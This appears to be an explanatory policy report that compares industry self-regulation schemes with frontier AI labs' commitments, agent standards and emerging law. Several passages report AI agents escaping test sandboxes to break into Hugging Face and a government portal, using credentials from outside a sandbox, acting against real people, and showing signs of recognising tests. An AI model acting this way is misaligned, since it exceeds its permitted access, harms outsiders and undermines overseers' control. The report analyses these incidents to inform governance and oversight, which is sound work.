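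From 2005, the association required members to get certified by an outside auditor. The auditors certified management practices, so a plant could pass without reducing its emissions. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents at 1,460 plants. These results give little reason to expect that adding auditors will fix a weak code, though they don't prove that certification had no effect.

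### The nuclear operators' institute

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against every plant. Barnett and King quote INPO's founding chairman, who described each plant's operator as "a hostage of each other licensee". Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to INPO (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

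INPO monitors the plants' operating data and sends teams to inspect them. The teams include people on loan from other utilities, who know from their own jobs where problems are often easy to miss. INPO gives each plant a numerical grade, which it shares with the industry's leaders but not the public. Chief executives must attend a meeting on the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who then chaired American Electric Power, told the magazine that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors but was less sure about two of its coal units.

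Poor performance can also cost money. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates, INPO's grades and pressure from the industry among the reasons it works. A single insurer covers essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020), so a plant with a bad record can't easily switch insurers. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also points to the Price-Anderson Act, a federal law that makes reactor owners share the cost of a serious accident at any one plant.

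The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to close. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and shut it down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the best-known study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needs to call on the NRC, because chief executives know that INPO could do so if they ignored a bad grade.

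US reactors have improved since then. According to government figures, they produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Output is partly a measure of safety, because reactors with frequent faults shut down often, but it also depends on how quickly a plant can refuel. The country has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this in a draft paper as a general problem for codes in concentrated industries. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained experience. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners more reason to keep reactors running. Camacho cites 1998 modelling by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute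 of Technology, who credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns, but a model can't replace a comparison with non-members. INPO's Jeff Place gives the utilities' teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. Fewer inspections could weaken that culture if it is strong partly because of the NRC.

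New companies also pose a challenge for the system. Of nine firms in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Another, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit. These firms haven't lived through an accident that nearly ended their business, and membership would take time and money now.

### Secure internet routing

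The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. The system has no built-in way to check these announcements. If a criminal's network falsely announced that it hosted a furniture maker's online shop, some customers' traffic would go to the criminal instead.

In 2014 a group of network operators started the Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS). Members must register their addresses in a public database and block false routing announcements from their customers. The Internet Society, a nonprofit, hosts the scheme. It sends members private monthly reports on how well they comply but doesn't name those that fail.

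*Mind Your MANRS* (Du, Testart and colleagues, 2022) compared MANRS members with other networks in May 2022. Members had signed, tamper-proof records for 58.2% of their address space, compared with 30.2% for non-members. The gap also appeared among networks of similar size. Among small networks, about 60% of members had valid signed records for everything they announced, compared with about 25% of non-members. Among large networks, no member passed on more than 1.1% of announcements that contradicted a signed record, while the worst non-member passed on 6.4%.

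Du and colleagues report that 83% of members fully met the blocking rule, but this figure includes networks that had no announcements to pass on and so couldn't fail. Of the 435 members that passed any on, 301 (69%) fully complied, but none of the 24 large ones did. Full compliance is a strict standard for a network with hundreds of customers, and the typical large member broke the rule on only 2.5% of its customers' announcements.

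These figures show that members behave better than non-members, but not that joining was the cause. Du and colleagues attribute much of the rise in members' signed records after 2020 to a new programme for cloud and content companies, which brought in firms such as Amazon and Cloudflare. Organisations can also choose which of their networks to enrol, and 30% had left some out. *Withdrawing the BGP Re-Routing Curtain* (2018) also suggested that members filter more strictly, again without establishing that membership was the cause.

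A 2019 study that Du and colleagues cite found no difference between MANRS members and non-members in blocking traffic with forged return addresses. MANRS recommends this step to internet providers but does not require it. The step mostly protects other people's networks, whereas signed records protect the network that makes them. Responsible Care similarly had better results on accidents than on pollution.

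The private reports seem to have put little pressure on members. Du and colleagues contacted six organisations about their failures, and five replied. Three read the monthly reports but wanted more usable detail, and the people who answered for the other two didn't know the reports existed. Two of the five soon corrected the problem, so some members were willing to fix mistakes once somebody pointed them out clearly.

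### What made the nuclear code different

| | Responsible Care | INPO | MANRS | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies around 2000 | Every US nuclear utility, NRC count 27 | More than 800 networks in 2022 | Six companies signed the Joint Commitment |
| Does one member's accident hurt the others? | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Yes, severely | Usually not | Probably, if it is serious |
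| Who sees the findings? | The association, from self-assessments | Other members' chief executives and, rarely, the regulator | Each member sees its own | Not settled |
| Who outside can punish? | Nobody, for breaking the code | A regulator and an insurer | Nobody | No federal agency with powers like the NRC's |

A shared reputation is evidently not enough to change behaviour, because the chemical companies had one too. It gave them a reason to look safer, which they could do with plant tours and advertisements. The nuclear operators couldn't rely on advertising as much, because inspectors who knew the work examined their plants.

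INPO keeps its grades private, so public findings don't explain its success either. Privacy may help, since a plant manager will probably admit more to an inspector who won't publish the answers. But the grades reach people who can embarrass or replace that manager, whereas some MANRS reports apparently went unread. Secrecy also means that nobody outside the industry can check INPO the way researchers checked Responsible Care. They discovered that program's failure to reduce pollution only because the law made plants publish their emissions.

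The two remaining factors are a small membership and the threat of outside punishment. A small membership makes it possible to put every chief executive in one room, but the threat of punishment seems more important because it works even on a member that doesn't mind being embarrassed. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, an early study of Responsible Care, suggests that voluntary compliance by most firms may depend on coercing the few that free-ride. But three cases that differ in so many ways can't settle which factor matters more, especially since INPO had every advantage at once.

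### Would peer pressure work on frontier labs?

There is a decent case that frontier labs could follow the nuclear industry's pattern. They are few, and their chief executives already meet. An engineer from one lab could probably judge another's containment better than most auditors could, and private inspections could cover details that no lab would publish. The labs also share a reputation. If one lab's agents shut down a hospital, Congress would be unlikely to restrict that lab alone.

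Competition doesn't necessarily remove this shared interest. Barnett and King cite a study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more of its market value than the company making the recall. A small incident at one lab might send customers to its rivals, but a large one could frighten customers away from all of them.

The first reason to doubt that a voluntary code would change AI labs' behaviour is that the labs compete to sell similar products to the same customers. Rees noted that regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility could help another improve without risking its own customers. A lab that delays a model for a month to fix its containment may lose business to one that doesn't, and a visiting engineer from a rival could learn trade secrets while checking the sandbox. Using retired staff or independent inspectors could reduce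 the risk to trade secrets, but not the risk of losing business through delay.

Labs also have no regulator equivalent to the NRC. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be backed by neither a government agency, as FINRA is, nor an insurer that every lab needs. Developers outside the group could cause a serious accident, and, like the reactor start-ups, they may see little reason to join.

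At present, the case against expecting a voluntary code to change AI labs' behaviour looks stronger than the case for it. The labs are few and largely share a reputation, which should help a code work. But without outside penalties, their code could easily turn out like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which reassured investors but didn't cut pollution. Peer pressure might still improve measures that protect the labs themselves, just as it may have reduced accidents at chemical companies under Responsible Care.

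Andrew King describes what effective programmes share in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The paper suggests that campaign groups, as well as regulators, can sometimes serve as the outside power that disciplines members. That is less promising for labs, because campaigners can't see inside an unreleased model's test environment. A closer copy of INPO would inspect each lab in private, show the grades to all six chief executives, and, if a lab refused to fix a serious problem, report it to an agency that could stop the experiment. The labs could set up the inspections and grades themselves, but only a legislature could give an agency that power.

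## Have joint commitments and standards changed how frontier labs deploy agents?

Frontier labs have been making joint promises about safety since 2023, and these probably led some companies to publish safety policies sooner than they otherwise would have. But there is little sign that a consortium standard has changed how the labs test or deploy agents. The Model Context Protocol's login rules have had some effect on the servers that agents connect to, mainly where a hosting company enforces them. Most of the visible changes at the labs in 2026 followed incidents or came from the labs' own policies.

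### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, label AI-made images and protect unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

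In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators.

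| Company | All 30 indicators | Weight security (3 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 33% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 0% |
| IBM | 53% | 0% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% | 0% |
| Palantir | 47% | 100% |
| Cohere | 43% | 0% |
| Scale AI | 40% | 0% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI | 37% | 0% |
| Apple | 13% | 0% |

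The low scores on weight security are the most worrying result for anyone concerned with theft. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in the summary and 23% in the detailed results. The averages differ only because Palantir has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point.

They may still have guarded their weights. A company may have good reason not to describe its defences, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had much less reason than OpenAI to worry about the theft of a frontier model.

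High scores can be misleading too. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of them made no models that produce either, so they met most of the indicators automatically. All sixteen met the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but this reporting also helps them advertise the models.

The added effect of the commitments is hard to measure, mainly because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the group that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the gap mostly reflects differences that existed before the companies signed.

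The founding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, looks like a more direct result. One commitment was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched theirs five days after the White House announcement, according to Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. But companies can't usually agree on a new industry body in five days, so they had probably planned it while negotiating the commitments. The Forum's six members at the end of 2024 were also the six highest scorers, averaging 74% against 41% for the rest. Membership may have raised their scores, or the companies that already cared most about safety may have been more likely to join.

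OpenAI had the highest score, including full marks for red-teaming, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The incident shows how little the commitments covered, because the White House text required a red-teaming programme for "major public releases" and OpenAI's agents were in an internal experiment. One incident can't show that the commitments were useless. Ee and O'Brien noted in 2023 that the companies hadn't said how test results would affect the decision to release a model, so a company could have found a model dangerous in testing and released it without breaking its red-teaming commitment.

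### The Seoul commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their most capable models. Four more have joined since. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. The list includes ten of the original sixteen, but not IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.

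Anthropic and OpenAI had published such policies in 2023, so for them the Seoul promise mostly formalized what they already did. Amazon, Meta and xAI published their first ones in February 2025, the month of the deadline. That timing is probably the best evidence that a joint commitment has changed any frontier developer's behavior. It concerns only published policies, however, and Stelling and colleagues gave most of those policies low scores.

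Labs could have adopted existing risk standards instead of writing their own policies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares the two and finds that risk standards have better-developed terms and methods and have long been used in fields such as aviation and medical devices. But the standards for AI predate general-purpose models and are updated less often than the labs' policies. The labs therefore had a decent reason to write their own, although doing so also let them choose what to promise.

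So far, the Frontier Model Forum has mostly described what its members do, though it was the obvious place to turn those policies into a common standard. Its report on safeguards covers controls "being employed or researched" by members, along with the controls' known limits. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments*, on testing models for dangerous abilities, calls itself "a snapshot of current practices". Its *Foundational Security Practices* argues that ordinary software security matters as much for frontier AI as the newer measures do.

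These documents almost entirely record existing practices. They could still help a new developer that doesn't know where to start, and the report on safeguards suggests that some safeguards, such as monitoring users, may suit companies that build on a lab's model. But there seems to be no published count of how many companies have adopted a practice because the Forum described it.

### What developers disclose about their agents

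The scores so far are for companies and their models. In the best survey of agents, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for public information on eight safety topics for each agent, such as sandboxing and outside testing, and found none for 135 of the 240 entries (56%).

- Only four agents had a system card (a report on a product's abilities, risks and safety tests) for the agent itself and not just for the model inside it. They were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
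- Developers had documented outside testing for three agents, all from OpenAI or Anthropic.
- For nine agents, developers described a sandbox or similar isolation.
- For 25 agents, developers had published no results from their own safety tests.

A system card for the model doesn't replace one for the agent. The furniture maker's agent went wrong because of its tools, memory and login, which a test of the model alone would not have included. The furniture maker would probably buy an agent for business workflows, and those agents had 66% of their safety entries blank, compared with 44% for chat products.

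The large AI companies disclosed the most, and Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight topics. Their joint commitments may have contributed to this, but these companies also have more staff and get more scrutiny. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so an agent with a blank entry may still have good security. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

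An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), likewise found plenty of information on what agents could do but little on their safety. The second edition used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing the two wouldn't show whether disclosure has improved.

Developers adopt standards that help them sell. Two-thirds of the agents in the newer edition supported the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Only five agents had no documented compliance with security or privacy standards such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, while ten had no safety framework. Business customers often ask for SOC 2 reports, but few have had a standard for agents to ask for. HubSpot reported SOC 2 compliance and an attack test by an outside party for its agents but did not publish the test's methods or results.

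Fewer agents followed standards that mostly benefit outsiders. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, a published internet standard that lets a website verify where a request came from. Six agents made their traffic look like an ordinary Chrome user's. Signed requests might have helped Hugging Face work out whose agents had attacked it, though an agent that breaks out of its sandbox could also avoid signing its requests.

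Nearly all existing agent standards are too recent to have affected these results. A new edition covering the same agents and topics could use the 2025 results as a baseline.

### How many servers follow the protocol's login rules?

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to check logins, because developers mainly used it to connect programs on their own computers. The March 2025 version based its login rules on OAuth, and the June version required servers to check that each access token was meant for them.

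*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed 7,973 live servers by finding possible servers through two search engines for internet-connected devices and sending each one an MCP greeting.

| Login check | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.0% |

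A server with no login check doesn't necessarily break the protocol, since authorisation is optional. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, left open by mistake, with more than 5,000 records that anyone could read. Among servers with some kind of check, only about half used OAuth and so were attempting to follow the protocol's main login rules.

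The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. These results probably make the whole group look less secure than it is, because the researchers had to leave out 316 servers where strict company access controls blocked the tests. Those servers may well be more secure.

Of the MCP servers tested, 96.6% had flaws in dynamic client registration, a feature that lets an unfamiliar program sign itself up with a server. The study included only servers with that feature, so the figure doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. The protocol had recommended dynamic client registration in March 2025, so the standard may have helped spread a feature that operators then set up badly. The November 2025 version recommends another method and keeps dynamic client registration mainly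 for compatibility.

MCP servers are more likely to require a login when the hosting company enforces it than when each operator decides. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers hosted by Smithery allowed access without a login, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its own OAuth login service in front of every server it hosts. The 35% may be imprecise, because the study collected detailed data on only seven open servers. Still, the difference is unlikely to come from more careful operators choosing Smithery, because the login service applies to every operator there.

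Here a shared protocol does seem to have improved security, with the hosting company as gatekeeper. Frontier labs could play a similar role, because they own many of the agents that connect to these servers. They could block their agents from sending a user's credentials to any server that fails the protocol's checks. That would protect customers from badly run tools, but it wouldn't stop an agent from misusing a well-run one.

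### Shared tests without a shared pass mark

Labs use some of the same tests. According to Staufer and colleagues, OpenAI used established benchmarks to evaluate ChatGPT Agent for risks such as helping with cyberattacks. A benchmark gives everyone the same tasks, which makes scores easier to compare, but each lab decides for itself what score is good enough.

Help Net Security reported in November that Anthropic had tested its Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in more than a third of the scenarios, while the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in about 3%. This is a large improvement in a behaviour that worries people about agents, but Anthropic set the test and decided that the result was acceptable, and no consortium standard defines a passing rate. Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion that it was being tested more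 often than those of other recent Claude models, so it may behave worse in real use.

Anthropic probably made most of the improvement before the companies signed the Joint Commitment on September 29, so the commitment's clause against entering other systems is unlikely to have been the main cause. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, did about as well as Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 system card in September.

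Governments have only recently begun to agree on how to test models. In July, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first joint guidance from a network of ten government members, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya. Common methods would make it easier to set a common pass mark later.

### Incidents, internal policy and law

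OpenAI's decision to hold back a model in September is the clearest recent case of a lab giving something up for safety. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards in alignment tests. No consortium document would have required the delay. The Joint Commitment came a day after the report, so OpenAI may have had it in mind, but the Hugging Face break-in two months earlier seems a likelier influence.

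Internal policy had worked much less well before the break-in. According to Duball's account of a New York Times report, OpenAI dismissed staff warnings, and executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and the Coalition for Secure AI at the time, but membership evidently didn't give the staff enough support to slow the tests. A specific rule, such as a ban on running these tests without live monitoring, might have given them a stronger argument, but executives in a hurry could have ignored a voluntary rule too.

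OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the same day as the shelving report. It proposes that labs should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It also offers initial guidelines on safeguards, operations and incident investigation, and OpenAI adds, "We’re working on a framework to codify these practices." The framework could change practice at Google or Anthropic if the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI adopts it, though at OpenAI it would mostly record lessons from July.

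The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, changed its methods quickly after a similar incident. In August it reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed how it designed them. It resumed most of its work only after making these changes. AISI had no product to sell, so it had less to lose from a pause than a lab would.

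Laws may also have changed how labs deploy agents, and they cover more of what happens inside the labs than the 2023 commitments did. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, California, New York and the European Union all require developers to plan for risks from models they use internally and to carry out those plans. This matters because labs use new models themselves before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

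It is too early to say how much these laws have changed the way labs deploy agents. *Trust but Verify* reports that California is still deciding how to implement its law (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). Lawsuits may be having a more immediate effect. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to defend its safeguards in court has a reason to improve them whether or not it belongs to a consortium.

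### What is done, promised and missing

On 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need. The paper starts from the premise that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. Most of the consortium documents are weakest at this stage because they focus on products and their users. AISI wants to develop its practices with industry so that they can inform formal standards later, and isn't trying to make them compulsory.

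The changes AISI made to its own tests are a good basis for judging the consortium documents, because AISI does similar work and has shown that the changes are feasible. The table adds a recovery step from NIST, NSA and CISA, and four needs that the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

| Practice | What the industry documents ask for | Status |
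|---|---|---|
| Tight limits on test agents' internet access | CoSAI's principles favour limited powers in general | Done at AISI; OpenAI's limits failed in July |
| Live monitoring of tests | The Joint Commitment covers "training and deployment" but doesn't name tests | Done at AISI; OpenAI had the software but didn't run it on the July tests |
| Checking containment before restarting after an incident | Apparently nothing specific | Recommended by the US agencies |
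| Independent checks of safety claims | The Joint Commitment requires an outside auditor | Promised, with no deadline for finishing an audit |
| Incident reports | SAFE would require them within four business days | Draft only; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined when it came out |
| An outside power to stop dangerous work | Apparently nothing | Missing |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Apparently nothing | Missing |

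The requirement in the third row might have made a difference in July, when the agents had a new message board within a day of OpenAI restarting its tests. A rule that somebody must try to break out of the repaired sandbox before any agent goes back in would be easy to follow and audit. A consortium could add such a rule quickly, because it reveals no trade secrets and would mostly just delay a lab by a few days.

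An industry group would find the last two rows much harder to write, because labs would have to give an outsider authority over their experiments or protect employees who report their own managers. The reported staff warnings at OpenAI suggest that protecting employees may be more useful than adding another technical control, since some employees had seen the problem months before the attack.

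## How does a voluntary standard become an obligation?

Other institutions can make an industry group's standard obligatory for a company, although the group itself can't give an outsider the power to stop a lab's experiments. A legislature can refer to the standard in a law or offer legal protection to companies that follow it. A court can use it to judge whether a company was careless, and a customer or insurer can write it into a contract. So far, contracts have produced the most specific obligations for AI agents, while the new AI laws mostly hold each lab to a document it wrote itself.

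### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety, has been in force since January 2026. Most of its reporting duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Lawfare explains. Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the bill summary on CalMatters, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer could presumably meet this requirement by explaining that it uses very few of them.

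Once the framework is public, the law requires the developer to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If Google wrote in its framework that it gives every agent a separate login, as some industry standard recommends, that recommendation would bind Google but not Anthropic. Google could later remove the promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

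This arrangement rewards vague writing, because a lab that writes an ambiguous rule can later argue about what it meant. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) describes an early example. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work alone for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

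*California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that a framework must assess catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Even so, the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. The law's definitions probably explain why. A developer has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

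SB 53 provides one way for an outside document to become binding. California's emergency office can designate federal guidance on incident reporting as equivalent to the state's own rules. A developer may then choose to follow that guidance instead, and if it does, violating the guidance counts as violating SB 53. SAFE, the industry's draft scheme for reporting incidents, couldn't qualify unless a federal agency adopted it.

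In their November Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer and colleagues defend letting labs design their own practices. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait leave people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws while giving officials some way to check the labs' claims. Much depends on choices California hasn't finished making, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues also want the state to make sure it learns of enough serious incidents, which seems like the most urgent repair after Hugging Face.

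The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal law to go further. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that agencies should be able to start formal standard-setting, draw on the best practices in industry commitments, and require companies to meet the resulting standards. That would turn a consortium's better ideas into rules for every lab, including those that never joined. But Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any comparable law by early December 2026, and New York and Illinois, the other states that have acted, have followed California's model.

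### Europe and Australia

The EU's AI Act gives standards a more formal role. The European Commission asks Europe's standards bodies to write a standard for a legal requirement, then cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited text, known as a harmonised standard, gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators start by assuming that it meets the requirement. The company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough. Most companies will probably follow the standard because that is easier. A consortium's text can get this status only if a formal standards body takes it up.

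Those standards are late, so in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. AI built into regulated products would have until August 2028. The European Parliament and national governments both backed those dates in 2026.

The rules for general-purpose models took effect sooner because a code of practice took the place of the missing harmonised standards. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from industry and others, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act until harmonised standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

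Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. SAFE's draft sets a similar deadline of four business days, but nobody could fine a company for missing it.

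Australia plans to legislate after an incident of its own. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for Medicare statistics without authorisation, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced six obligations for developers of the most advanced models:

- keep security controls in place during development and deployment
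- identify and manage serious risks
- submit models to independent evaluation
- tell the government quickly about significant incidents
- publish safety and security frameworks
- update their practices as standards evolve

None of this is law yet, despite the word "mandated" in the headline. The government expects to introduce a bill in early 2027 and create a regulator to enforce it, but it hasn't set the penalties. The last obligation could make a consortium standard binding. Its effect could be large if the regulator names the standards that count, but very small if each lab chooses its own.

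### The tugboats without radios

Negligence law can make a voluntary standard matter even to companies that never agreed to it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and so caused them harm. Judges and juries often look at industry practice to decide how much care was reasonable, which the law calls the standard of care. A company's defense is stronger if it followed a published standard and weaker if it ignored one, but neither fact decides the case.

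The classic American ruling is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. Only one tug company in the area supplied its boats with radios, so the owners had followed common practice, but Judge Learned Hand's court still held them liable. Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

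In a later case about a barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand put the idea as a formula. A company is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose having Maria approve every payment would cost the furniture maker €2,000 a year and remove a 10% yearly chance of losing a customer's €50,000 deposit. The expected loss is €5,000 a year, more than the precaution costs, so leaving the agent unsupervised would be negligent under the formula, even if every other furniture maker did the same. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but a standard can still help them assess the cost of a precaution, because it shows that companies know about the precaution and can afford it.

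A consortium standard that merely records what the companies that wrote it do won't necessarily protect them in court, and it may pose a greater legal risk to a company that does less. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that civil suits over rogue agents would most likely depend on whether the lab took precautions against foreseeable harm, and that frequent incidents would make such harm easier to foresee. This is a problem for SAFE, because each near miss that a lab reports could later help a plaintiff prove that the lab knew about the danger.

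### The cases against OpenAI

In California's suit of 16 November, the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, which in California includes deceptive business practices. He doesn't claim negligence, but much of his argument would fit a negligence case. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous.

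*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified. The tug owners made a similar defence. This argument could hurt OpenAI, since a problem known to every lab is hard to call unforeseeable. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that no affordable precaution would have worked, but it had monitoring software that it didn't run.

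Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled while it was breaking its own internal policies. If a court accepts this theory, a public promise to follow a consortium standard could become enforceable without any AI law, and labs may respond by promising less.

The fines may matter least of the remedies California is seeking from OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, and that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000 across both defendants. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which could make the total far larger. The state also wants the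 profits from the alleged violations and a binding order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. A judge writing such an order could borrow from existing guidance, such as the federal agencies' advice to send agents' network traffic through a monitored gateway. OpenAI would then have to follow that advice or be in contempt of court.

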